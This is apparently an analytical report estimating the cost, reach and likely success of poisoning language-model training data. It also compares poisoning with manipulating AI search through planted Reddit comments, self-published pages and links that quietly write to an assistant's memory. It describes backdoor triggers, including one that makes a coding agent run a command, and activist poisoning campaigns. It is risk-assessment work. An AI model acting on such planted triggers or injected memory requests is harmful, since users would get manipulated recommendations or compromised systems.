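Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether post-training contradicts the planted behaviour. Harmful answers and bad conduct, which safety data contradicts, disappeared or reversed. The habit of producing gibberish after a nonsense phrase stayed, and ordinary post-training data probably contains nothing that contradicts it. Brand preferences are probably somewhere in between, since chat data includes many balanced comparisons but few of Citroen and Renault. *Sleeper Agents* is an exception because its backdoors withstood safety training, but it used a large dose of poisoned data late in training.

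The number of poisoned tokens explains some of the remaining variation in how long backdoors last. The most persistent ones used at least a million poisoned tokens, and usually 100 million. The best-known dose, 250 documents, contains only 420,000 tokens, fewer than the smallest dose whose backdoor clearly survived post-training in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

The effect of model size is harder to explain. Persistence rose with size in Hu and colleagues' experiment, fell in Graf and colleagues', and showed no trend in Zhan and colleagues'. This may be because larger models learn everything faster, including whatever post-training teaches in place of the poison. Size would then help the attacker unless post-training teaches something that competes with the poison, in which case it would hurt. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

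The amount of post-training varies too. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers, far more than Hu and colleagues. Companies with the most capable models presumably use even more, but they don't publish the figures. Results from light post-training are therefore likely to overstate the attacker's success, especially at changing a model's beliefs.

### How many people a successful attack reaches

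An attack's reach in one year can be estimated as

reach = *M* × *U* × *a*

where *M* is the number of models that pick up the effect, *U* is the average number of users per model, and *a* is the share of those users who encounter the planted behaviour.

*M* could be large because many developers draw on one archive. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3's dataset and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. Datasets also stay in use for years. Hu and colleagues trained on FineWeb for a paper published in October 2026, more than two years after the dataset's release. A poisoned page can therefore enter the training data of new models long after its owner has taken it down.

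However, developers who use the same archive may end up with different amounts of poisoned data, because they extract and filter it differently. Many models trained on public datasets are research models with almost no users. The models that matter most to an attacker belong to a few large companies, which may rely on their own crawls. Poisoning can also reach more users when one company builds on another's model. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, which the coding-tool company Cursor built from Kimi K2.5. But each adaptation adds more clean training, which removed most of a backdoor's effect in their own tests.

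For a backdoor, *a* depends on who supplies the trigger. Nobody types a nonsense phrase by accident, and Hu and colleagues' models produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger. The attacker must therefore put the phrase where a model will read it, and the attack affects only people whose chatbot or agent reads that text. A website owner who wants AI systems to fail on the owner's own pages can easily do this, a use that Zhang and colleagues suggest. The attacker doesn't have to plant a trigger made of ordinary words, but it affects only people who happen to use those words.

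For a belief attack, *a* is the share of users who ask about the subject. No source here measures this share or the number of users who depend on a given archive, so all the inputs below are assumed. The last row is inferred from those inputs and the 2.6 points that remained in Graf and colleagues' largest model, assuming each person asks one question.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
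| Models affected, *M* | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Users per model, *U* | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Share who ask in a year, *a* | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| People reached | 10 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| Answers changed | Fewer than 1 | 78 | 26,000 |

The choice of subject makes a hundredfold difference here, so a little-known product offers less reach even if it is an easier target.

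A changed answer doesn't always change a decision. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models of up to 48 billion parameters on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. But when a fixed rule chose a capital using only a model's yes-or-no answers to related questions, it chose the false one only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. If a similar fraction carried over to brand choices, the 78 changed answers in the middle case would lead to between 1 and 11 changed decisions. The fraction could be much higher for shoppers who buy whatever the chatbot recommends.

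The gap also hurts the defender, because a developer who checks only direct answers would miss some of the changed decisions. In the smallest of these models, at half that dose, 26 of the 63 decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one involved facts that the model still got right when asked directly.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Claims of such arrests appeared in 15 of its 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Some of these answers left out the false number in the posts, but the story matters more to a propagandist than the number. Both experiments used concentrated doses in continued training, so they are evidence about what happens after a false belief has formed, not how easily web pages can create one.

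### The whole chain

The probability of success is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(dose arrives) × P(effect forms) × P(survives midtraining) × P(survives post-training) × P(reaches users)

Each factor assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, and *s* is the product of every factor after the first. An assessor has to avoid counting a step twice. For instance, Zhang and colleagues' results after post-training already include the chance that the effect formed at all. The success rate of a planted backdoor also differs from the chance that an attack achieves its goal. A command that appears on 1.4% of prompts may be enough for a thief who needs one victim, but it is too rare for a website owner who wants gibberish every time.

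The table applies the chain to two attacks on the reference case. In the first, a website owner gets 250 documents into the training data so that a model produces gibberish when it reads the owner's marked pages. In the second, a firm gets 10,000 comments (about 520,000 tokens) into the training data, and succeeds if the assistant's written answers favour its brand at least two percentage points more often than they otherwise would.

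| Link | Backdoor, low to high | Belief, low to high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose arrives | 50% to 95% | 50% to 95% | Assumed, from the earlier example of linked removals |
| Effect forms | 50% to 95% | 10% to 90% | Inferred from smaller models |
| Survives midtraining | 50% to 90% | 50% to 90% | Assumed |
| Survives post-training | 10% to 80% | 5% to 50% | Inferred from conflicting tests |
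| Reaches users | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% | Assumed |
| ***s*, the last four links** | **0.25% to 62%** | **0.05% to 32%** | Inferred |
| **All five links** | **0.13% to 58%** | **0.03% to 31%** | Inferred |

For the backdoor, the last link is the chance that the model reads the marked page with the trigger still in the text. For the belief attack, it is the chance that a preference measured in probabilities also appears in the answers people read. The first link already includes the risk that one filtering rule removes everything, so an assessor who uses it should not also multiply *s* by 1 − *q*.

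The low totals assume that every link goes badly for the attacker, and the high totals assume that every link goes well. The geometric mean of the low and high totals is a reasonable working value for *s*, about 4% for the backdoor and 1% for the belief attack. Both are below the 10% used in the toy example, which favored the attacker.

All five links are extrapolations for frontier models, the most capable ones. Companies don't publish what their crawlers and filters keep. The largest models tested for whether a backdoor forms had 13 billion parameters, and the largest tested for whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist through post-training had 7 billion. How midtraining affects a backdoor is unknown at any model size, and nobody has counted how often a deployed chatbot encounters a trigger or passes a planted preference on to a customer.

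Developers could measure the middle three links together. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in a large training run, at several doses, and check which ones still work in the finished assistant.

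## When poisoning is worth the attacker's money

Published figures make poisoning look cheap for what it might achieve. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites the two best-known, the 250-document backdoor and the $60 attack on image datasets. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document experiment, says a backdoor could be used to steal sensitive data. But there are few confirmed cases of an outsider changing a deployed model this way.

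Nobody seems to be counting poisoning attacks. In *Data poisoning*, the security company Vectra AI reports that it found no incidence figure in any analyst or survey source it checked. Lakera, also a security company, writes of a "spate of real-world cases", but it counts attacks on look-up systems and software tools as poisoning too. Vectra AI calls the threat "no longer theoretical", citing malware in a popular model repository and the experiment with medical misinformation, but in neither case did planted web text change a product that people use.

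A lack of known poisoning attacks could mean that attackers expect too little in return, that defenders are missing successful attacks, or that poisoned data is in place but has not yet taken effect. Only the first explanation would be reassuring, and it would apply only to attackers who want money.

### Missed attacks and attacks still to come

Detection is plausibly poor because, as Anand points out, training data is so large and varied that a few hundred files can go unnoticed. Developers may also have too little reason to look. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them don't suffer the consequences. In their example, American banks generally had to refund disputed card payments, while British banks could usually blame the customer. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered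 more fraud, apparently because their staff grew careless.

If their argument is right, protection will be weak where the harm falls on someone other than the seller and buyers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one. Belief manipulation meets both conditions. If a poisoned chatbot recommends the wrong washing machine, the shopper and the rival manufacturer lose, and neither can inspect the training data. The argument applies less well to a backdoor that steals from a developer's own business customers, because the developer may lose those customers.

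Delay could also explain some of the lack of reported attacks. Souly and colleagues published the 250-document result in October 2025. With the usual lag of six months to a year, anyone who started publishing poison that month would have seen the first results between April and October 2026. That is barely one generation of models. But the $60 estimate dates from 2023 and the first pretraining experiments on product preferences from 2024, so firms interested in promoting products this way have had time to try. Delay therefore explains the lack of reported backdoors better than the lack of reported brand promotion.

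### Attacks that work but lose money

Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why most internet users escape harm despite poor security. In one survey they cite, 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet estimates put the share of users who lose control of an account each year below 5%. Their explanation is that an attack on a large population has to pay on average, with the failures included. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker's expected profit is

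expected profit = (1 − *B*) × Σ(*p*ᵢ × *G*ᵢ) − *C*

Here *p*ᵢ is the chance that user *i* falls for the attack, *G*ᵢ is the gain from that user, *B* is the chance that somebody else, such as a bank, blocks the theft, and *C* is the cost of attacking everyone.

Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as a bank password, and software can find the dog's name online for 1% of those people and the bank username for 1% of the remainder. An attacker then gets into one account per million people. If 100 attackers try the same thing, they all reach the same account and share what is in it. Each attacker's average return per person targeted is one hundred-millionth of that account's balance.

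The model applies to attackers who want only money, attack many strangers at once, and can't tell beforehand who is worth attacking. A firm that promotes a product through poisoned web text roughly fits. Florêncio and Herley give five reasons why such an attack might lose money, and the table applies them to poisoning. The judgements in the right-hand column are inferences from the earlier estimates.

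| Reason an attack loses money | Does it apply to poisoning? |
|---|---|
| It succeeds too rarely | Probably. The whole chain, from delivery to users, succeeds about 3% of the time for a simple backdoor and 1% for a belief attack |
| The average victim is worth too little | Usually, for brand promotion. Less so for a backdoor in an agent with access to a company's systems |
| Attackers share the same gain | Partly. Rival brands can cancel each other out, but a secret trigger keeps others away |
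| Another attack pays better | Yes, for most promotion, because AI search is easier to manipulate |
| Somebody else blocks the gain | Partly. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but has to notice the problem first |

The 3% and 1% are middle values from the wide ranges estimated earlier. Souly and colleagues say they have not shown that any attack survives realistic post-training, so the low ends of those ranges are worth taking seriously.

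However, average earnings are a less useful guide to poisoning than to password theft. Florêncio and Herley assume that an attacker reaches at least thousands of people, enough for good and bad luck to average out. Someone poisoning training data targets perhaps one to ten models, several of which may use similar filters. Most attempts would earn nothing and a few might earn a lot. So even if poisoning loses money on average, some people may occasionally try it, especially those who overestimate their chances.

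Poisoners also take longer than spammers, who know within days, to learn whether an attack made a profit. According to Florêncio and Herley, criminals repeat and copy whatever makes a profit and abandon whatever doesn't. A profitable poisoning method would take years to spread this way, so the low number of poisoning attacks today is weaker evidence of poor returns than an equally low number of email frauds would be.

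### What reduces the gain

The wait before a model's release reduces the attacker's gain because money that arrives later is worth less and the plan may go out of date. For example, a firm might discontinue the product, or the developer might change its filters. Souly and colleagues note that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

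An attacker also can't choose which model the poison affects. If five models each have an independent 3% chance of being affected, there is a 14% chance that at least one will be. An attacker who wants to influence the customers of one particular chatbot is therefore much less likely to succeed than one who would accept any of the five.

Being unable to test an attack before launch may cost the attacker more than the delay does. If an attack costs $1,000 and works 3% of the time, the attacker spends an average of about $33,000 per success. If a $100 trial could reveal which attempts would work, the average would fall to about $4,200, because the attacker would pay the remaining $900 only once. An attacker can weed out some bad poison with trials on their own small model, like those that Muhamed and colleagues priced, but can't predict from them what another company's crawler, filters and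 post-training will do.

Even a successful attacker may not keep all the benefit. Competitors can plant text of their own, and anyone who discovers a backdoor's trigger can use it. Text that makes a model favour a whole type of product helps every company that sells it.

Selling the result is harder still. Herley, in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, points out that an attacker who gains access to a computer or an account still has to turn that access into money. Stolen login details sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, and a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Criminals paid about $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in rich countries. At those prices, a $1,000 backdoor with a 3% chance of working would have to deliver roughly 190,000 to 330,000 machines each time it worked to break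 even on average. The prices are more than a decade old, and access through a company's coding agent could be worth far more than access to a home computer.

Buyers would also have trouble checking whether a backdoor works. Anderson and Moore describe the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart won't pay $2,000, so owners of good cars stop selling and the price falls to nearly $1,000. A backdoor that failed to form is worth nothing, so the price of an untested one could fall almost to zero. A seller could demonstrate the backdoor once the model is released, but by then part of the model's useful life has gone.

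### Break-even probabilities

Adding delay and lost benefit to the earlier equation gives

expected gain = *P* × *k* × *V* / (1 + *r*)^*t* − *C*

*P* is the chance that the whole attack succeeds, including delivery of the dose. *V* is the value of success, *k* the share of it that the attacker keeps, *r* the yearly discount rate, *t* the number of years until the money arrives, and *C* the total cost. The attack breaks even when

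*P* = *C* × (1 + *r*)^*t* / (*k* × *V*)

The table gives this probability for a $1,000 attack. It assumes a 20% discount rate and an average wait of 18 months, which covers the time before release and some time for sales afterwards.

| Value of success | Paid at once, all kept | Paid after 18 months, all kept | Paid after 18 months, half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 20% | 26% | 53% |
| $50,000 | 2% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
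| $500,000 | 0.2% | 0.26% | 0.53% |

At the working estimate of a 3% chance of success, a backdoor that would bring in $50,000 roughly breaks even if the attacker keeps the full benefit. A belief attack with the same benefit and a 1% chance of success loses money. If the benefit is $500,000, both attacks are profitable even when the attacker keeps only half, although the most pessimistic estimates of success for each would still produce a loss. Waiting for the benefit raises the break-even probability by less than a third, so the ordinary cost of delay matters much less than uncertainty about whether the attack works.

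Few brands could expect a successful attack to be worth $50,000. The middle case in the earlier estimate of reach had 78 changed answers and between 1 and 11 changed decisions. Assuming each changed decision brings $100 in profit, success is worth about $1,100 at most, which is less than the $1,315 needed to break even after 18 months, even if the attack were certain to work. In the high case, with 26,000 changed answers, success is worth between $44,000 and $370,000. A belief attack with a 1% chance of working breaks even when success is worth about $131,000, so it could pay for a very popular product if the firm can carry it out for $1,000. Posting the necessary comments by hand would cost far more.

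Low expected gain is therefore enough to explain the lack of cases for most commercial promotion, without assuming that detection is poor. The financial case is stronger for thieves, since one break-in at a large company might be worth more than $500,000.

### Manipulating AI search instead

Florêncio and Herley's model also predicts that attackers will ignore a profitable method if another pays better. For promotion, planting text where AI search will find it usually pays better than poisoning training data. Firms already know this kind of work from ordinary search optimisation. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) cites a figure of more than $80 billion a year for that industry.

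Three researchers at Cornell Tech studied AI agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. They asked three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. The agents often retrieved the same Reddit threads and other public pages for differently worded questions on one topic. The researchers then simulated an attack on one of these pages. They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the copy the agent received, without changing the real page.

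Depending on the system, the agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs and named the invented product in 22% to 37% of all reports. In runs where they retrieved the page, they named the product 38% to 51% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives this last range as the share of reports citing the text, but the detailed results show that it is the share naming the product.) When the agents read whole Reddit threads and the planted text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved, they still named the product in 30% to 53% of the runs that included the text.

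Results varied widely by topic. No planted text appeared for weight-loss supplements, and an invented cryptocurrency was seldom recommended. In a later test with 460 varied questions about supplements, the agent recommended a non-existent compound 10% of the time. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, to write their reports, and a stronger model might be less likely to accept planted claims.

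404 Media reported the study in June in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* and related it to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The Cornell team couldn't test the attack on those products without posting false claims on the live web, but it compared their citations, and exposure looks very uneven. Public posting sites supplied 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 in OpenAI's equivalent. The team also didn't measure how long a search engine takes to index a new comment or how soon moderators would delete it.

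A BBC journalist, Thomas Germain, tried something similar on the live web in February 2026. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. According to the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it as fact. The claim was easy to plant because hardly anyone else had written about the subject.

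Readers discussed this test in the comments on *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Despite the post's title, the result can't have come from training, because nobody could have trained and released a new model on the article within a day. The effect can also fade quickly. On 25 February, a week after the BBC's report, a commenter asked the chatbot Grok about the championship, and it described the article as a deliberate fake.

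Some companies have found an even cheaper method. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were publishing links that opened a visitor's AI assistant with a hidden request to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of checking links in email traffic, its researchers found 50 such requests from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries. Free tools made the links easy to create. Each request, if it works, changes one user's saved memory and has no effect on the model. Microsoft counted attempts, not sales, and says the results varied between assistants and over time.

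The Microsoft report is the best evidence here that low returns explain the shortage of commercial poisoning. It shows that ordinary companies are willing to manipulate AI recommendations, so scruples and fear of lawsuits can't be stopping all of them from poisoning training data. They apparently chose a method that was free and immediate. The comparison is imperfect because a suspicious link is much easier to spot than poisoned training data, but the report does show that some of the demand for manipulating AI has gone to links.

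| Method | Cost | Speed | Can the attacker measure the effect? | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning pretraining data | $1,000 in the example above, more for comments posted by hand | Usually six months to a year before release | Only after release, with search switched off | As long as the model is in use, and possibly in later models trained on the same pages |
| Comment on a page that AI search uses | $0.67 by hand, plus time to find the page (assumed) | Depends on the search engine; not measured | Yes, by asking the question | Until moderators delete it or searches stop returning the page |
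| Page on the attacker's own site | About $7 for 20 minutes' work, if the site already exists (inferred) | Less than 24 hours in the BBC's test | Yes, by asking the question | Until searches drop the page or somebody exposes it |
| Link that changes an assistant's memory | Almost nothing | As soon as a user clicks | Poorly, since the memory is private | Until the user deletes the entry or the provider blocks the method |

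Persistence is the main advantage of poisoning training data, but it rarely makes up for the low chance of success. An attacker who had to replace a $10 search placement every day would spend $3,650 a year, about a ninth of the $33,000 that the $1,000 training attack costs per success on average.

### Who would still poison training data

Training data is the better target when search manipulation can't achieve the attacker's goal. Many models run without web access, inside a company's own systems or on a user's computer, so planted search results never reach them. Poisoning also suits attackers who want a model to behave differently when it sees a particular piece of text, wherever that text comes from. Examples include a thief who wants a coding agent to run a command and a website owner who wants AI systems to fail on the owner's pages.

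Secrecy can also justify the expense. Ordinary users see no sign of a backdoor, whereas anyone who asks the right question can see a manipulated search answer and often follow its citation to the planted text. This secrecy is worth most to a state, which can wait a long time for a payoff and pay for many attempts, knowing that most will fail.

Florêncio and Herley deliberately leave out revenge, curiosity and the desire for fame, so their model is of little use for predicting what people with such motives will do. For activists who object to AI companies' use of their work, publishing the poison may be satisfying in itself. Someone who would happily spend $135 on a protest website doesn't need a 3% chance of success, or any chance, so low expected profit is no reason to expect fewer attacks of this kind.

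Some data owners may instead want a hidden effect to prove that a developer trained on their text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) taught language models a secret response by poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The secret never appeared in the data, and the models' scores on standard tests didn't suffer. The researchers could later detect the response, with less than a 1 in 10⁵⁵ probability of a chance match. This solves the problem of measuring the effect, but only after the model is trained. Using the method on a large model might be expensive. If the effect depends on the share of data poisoned, 0.005% of the reference case is 500,000 documents, which would cost about $70,000 to publish on the owner's own sites even if every one reached the training data.

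## What individuals and firms can achieve

The two estimates below apply the values and ranges from the earlier sections to the reference case. The first is for a lone person who wants chatbots to produce gibberish when they read that person's web pages, and the second is for a firm that wants chatbots to favour its brand over a rival's. Both attacks look affordable but would probably fail. Several of the low and high values are guesses, so the ranges are not confidence intervals.

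### A lone person planting a backdoor

Publishing on one's own websites is the cheapest route that needs nobody else's permission. The central value for the dose is 250 documents, which worked for Souly and colleagues at every model size. The low value is 150, which lies between that number and the 100 documents that failed. The high value is 2,800, the earlier upper limit for a small model trained on far more text than usual.

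Public filtering pipelines passed between 1% and 47% of ordinary English pages. If about 7% pass (the geometric mean) and a crawler visits half of the pages on the new sites, about 3.5% of published pages reach the training data. The person therefore has to publish 29 pages for each one that gets in. Getting 250 pages in takes 7,250 pages on eight sites, for about $1,000.

Reach is easiest to count as visits to the owner's website. Suppose chatbots open its pages 10,000 times a year, and the affected models make a tenth of those visits. A working backdoor would then spoil 1,000 visits a year. With a 3% chance that the whole attack works, the owner can expect 30 spoiled visits for $1,000, or about $33 each. The last two columns show how that $33 changes when one input moves to its low or high value and the others stay fixed.

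| Input | Low | Central | High | Cost per spoiled visit at low value | At high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose in documents (inferred) | 150 | 250 | 2,800 | $20 | $370 |
| Pages published per page that gets in (partly assumed) | 2 | 29 | 1,000 | $4.50 | $1,200 |
| Price per page (assumed) | $0.01 | $0.14 | $1.35 | $2.40 | $320 |
| Chance that the whole attack works (inferred) | 0.13% | 3% | 58% | $770 | $1.70 |
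| Visits spoiled in a year if it works (assumed) | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | $3,300 | $0.67 |

The lowest price applies to an attacker who already has a website and pays only to generate text. The highest applies to one who puts only 100 pages on each site. Combining the extremes of the first two rows gives a range of 300 to 2.8 million pages.

Reach affects the estimate most, by a factor of about 5,000, but nobody has measured it. An owner who would be satisfied if one model failed can ignore reach, and the chance of success then matters most. The dose matters least, although it is the best-measured input and the one people quote. Settling whether the true dose is 250 or 600 would therefore improve an assessor's estimate less than finding out whether a backdoor made with a dose of that size survives post-training.

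Backdoors with more complicated behaviour are probably too expensive for one person. Making an AI agent run a command would take 50,000 short documents by the earlier starting estimate, and these would cost about $200,000 at the same central values.

TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports a different and much cheaper attack, in which Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer in Manchester, poisoned an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download) in an hour for less than $100. She apparently altered her own copy, so, as with the poisoned checkpoints described earlier, the obstacle is getting other people to use it.

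### What activists have done so far

Poison Fountain, which launched publicly in January 2026, is the best-known attempt by activists to poison language models. Website owners who support the project pass its flawed text and code on to AI crawlers. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's statement that machine intelligence threatens humanity and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An insider told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

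Few people seem to be keeping the project going. Zhang and colleagues, the CISPA team that traced the service's output, also studied its Reddit group, r/PoisonFountain. The developer wrote 54% of the posts whose author was known and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June. About 40% of the threads contained a claim that the poison works, and 16% contained doubts.

The team found 14 documents from the service in Common Crawl, all from the developer's own address. The one independent deployment the team could check had left no trace in the archive. Other volunteers may have had more success without announcing it on Reddit, but so far there is evidence only of the developer's output reaching the archive.

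Data poisoning is a small share of the actions that opponents of AI discuss. A CISPA team searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities from November 2022 to June 2026 and found 3,312 that described a concrete action against AI. Only 151 (4.6%) involved data poisoning. Far more dealt with detecting AI-written text or altering images to protect them.

The team counted 151 posts that proposed or discussed an action, which is not a count of attacks. It also put most posts about Nightshade, a tool that poisons image generators, under image protection. Adding all 465 mentions of Nightshade would raise the percentage to at most 19%. The search terms also missed most actions that didn't name a tool. Still, most website owners who object to AI crawlers probably just block them. By July 2025, according to the same study, more than a million Cloudflare customers had opted to do so. Blocking a crawler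 also stops it from collecting poisoned content, so an owner can't use both methods against the same crawler.

Reddit's r/poisonai, which some reports call r/poison, has attracted a much larger audience. It had 46,000 followers in August, seven months after its creation, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members post absurd stories as news, hoping AI systems will repeat them. One post, cited in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, announced that US regulators had classified vanilla soy lattes as bean soup.

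In June, the AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users a claim that President Trump had died of rabies on June 7. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model had "absorbed" the story. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an automatically generated entry, attributed the error to poisoned training data.

The false answer almost certainly came from web search rather than training data. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, the feature, Search Assist, scans the web for relevant pages, writes an answer from them and links to one or two sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The database dates the incident to 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death, which is too soon for a newly trained model to have learned the story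 and been released. DuckDuckGo said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and it soon fixed the answer, which would have been much harder if a model had learned the story in training.

The same posts might still end up in training data, but hundreds of different jokes are no better suited to changing a model than Poison Fountain's many different errors.

### Nightshade, an earlier campaign

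Artists had a poisoning tool before opponents of language models did. *Nightshade* (2023) describes barely noticeable changes to an image that teach an image generator the wrong meaning of a word. In tests, fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator. People downloaded the free application 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024. By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that disguises an artist's style, had been downloaded more than 8.8 million times in total, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025).

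Nightshade's developers expected some companies to try to filter out Nightshade images. They argued that this would still help artists, because a company that discards those images is no longer training on the artists' work.

*LightShed*, a 2025 study, weakened that argument considerably. Its software recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images without wrongly flagging any clean ones. It could then remove the changes, so a company wouldn't have to discard the images. Hanna Foerster, the study's first author, told the University of Cambridge that artists who use such tools are "still at risk" of having their work used without consent. Earlier researchers had found that even enlarging an image could weaken this kind of protection. A new defence doesn't change the cost to artists, but it can remove the benefit, including for images already published.

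The table separates three things that news reports often treat as the same. A large number of downloads or followers shows that people are interested in poisoning, but not that any poison reached a model.

| Campaign | Evidence of attempts | Found in crawls or datasets | Effect on a model that a company released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | A working service, with 11 updates in five months | 14 documents in Common Crawl | None reported |
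| r/poisonai | About 46,000 followers | Not measured | None reported; one false answer from AI search |
| Nightshade | 250,000 downloads in five days | Not measured | None reported outside researchers' tests |

### A firm shifting a brand comparison

A firm has more money than an activist, but it needs a larger dose and has more to lose if it is caught. Suppose it publishes pages that compare its brand favourably with a rival's, on sites that hide the connection. The central value for the dose is 3,000 pages. The low value is 500 pages, which contain about as many tokens as shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model that Graf and colleagues tested. The high value of 100,000 pages applies if the effect depends on the poison's share of the training data.

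*Layer of Truth* (2025) gives some reason to take the high value seriously. It further trained existing models on text that contradicted known facts. When a tenth of the new text was poisoned, the models preferred the false answer only 5% to 9% of the time, and when half was poisoned, 27% to 33% of the time. Facts that a model has already learned may be harder to overturn than a mild preference between two car makers, but a tenth is a far larger share than a firm could achieve on the web.

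If one in every 29 published pages gets into the training data, the firm needs to publish 87,000 pages. The cost per page rises to $0.47 because the firm would presumably pay someone to spend a minute checking each page before publication. Publishing all the pages would then cost about $41,000.

The risk of exposure adds an expected $50,000, assuming a 10% chance that the firm loses $500,000 in legal costs, penalties and lost sales. This more than doubles the firm's total cost, to $91,000. The table's low value uses the earlier example of a 1% chance of losing $100,000, and its high value uses a 30% chance of losing $5 million.

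In the middle case described earlier, a successful attack reached 3,000 people and changed 78 answers. With a 1% chance of success, the firm can expect to change 0.78 answers, at about $117,000 per changed answer.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Cost per changed answer at low value | At high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose in pages (inferred) | 500 | 3,000 | 100,000 | $73,000 | $1.8 million |
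| Pages published per page that gets in (partly assumed) | 2 | 29 | 1,000 | $68,000 | $1.9 million |
| Price per page (assumed) | $0.01 | $0.47 | $1.68 | $65,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected cost of exposure (assumed) | $1,000 | $50,000 | $1.5 million | $54,000 | $2 million |
| Chance that the whole attack works (inferred) | 0.03% | 1% | 31% | $3.9 million | $3,800 |
| People reached if it works (assumed) | 10 | 3,000 | 1 million | $35 million | $350 |

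Reach again matters most, followed by the chance of success. Changing only one value doesn't make the attack worthwhile at the $100 of profit per changed decision assumed earlier. If reach and the chance of success are both at their high values, the cost falls to about $11 per changed answer. But most changed answers don't change a decision, so the cost per changed decision is between about $80 and $660, and the firm still has to wait for the money. With the central values and an 18-month wait, success would have to be worth about $12 million for the firm to break even.

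These figures apply to a firm that publishes the pages only to influence training. Few firms would do that, because the pages can also serve other purposes.

### Where marketing turns into poisoning

Koebler's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (404 Media, June 2026) covers r/biohackers, a Reddit group about supplements and experimental drugs. Its moderators said that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy had been covertly flooding the group with posts for chatbots to pick up. The moderators then banned new posts on both subjects. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) adds that marketing agencies took part.

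The moderators attributed the spam to AI search engines that increasingly take their answers from Reddit, and called the practice by its industry name, answer engine optimisation. So the companies were apparently targeting search rather than training. The moderators' account is good evidence that firms are trying to influence chatbot answers, but it doesn't show how many answers changed.

When a company writes a single post on r/biohackers, customers can read it the same day, an AI search tool may retrieve it the same week, and a crawler may copy it into the training data of a model released the following year. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, similarly told AdNews that what one person calls poisoning "might be a brand campaign" to another.

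Data poisoning has to be deliberate, but a manufacturer's honest product page may shift a model's preferences as much as a planted comment, and crawling doesn't reveal the author's intent. To draw a workable boundary, an assessor has to look for outward signs such as hidden sponsorship, false claims, or many accounts repeating one message. These signs don't prove that a firm meant to influence training, but they identify the harmful behaviour.

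This overlap weakens the reassuring conclusion of the firm estimate. If a firm already pays for 87,000 pages for search optimisation, their effect on training costs it nothing extra. The expected benefit is still less than one changed answer in the central case, but the firm doesn't need to decide that poisoning is worth $91,000. Promotional text could build up in training data without anyone planning an attack, especially where one seller is much more active than its rivals.

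The risk of being caught and penalized is the main thing that might deter firms, and it grows with the size of the campaign. A hypothetical penalty of $10 for each of 87,000 pages would come to $870,000. Competitors may sue, undisclosed advertising can break consumer-protection law, and fake accounts break most platforms' rules. Common Crawl keeps dated copies of pages that their owners have since deleted, so a former employee or a rival's lawyer could find the evidence years later.

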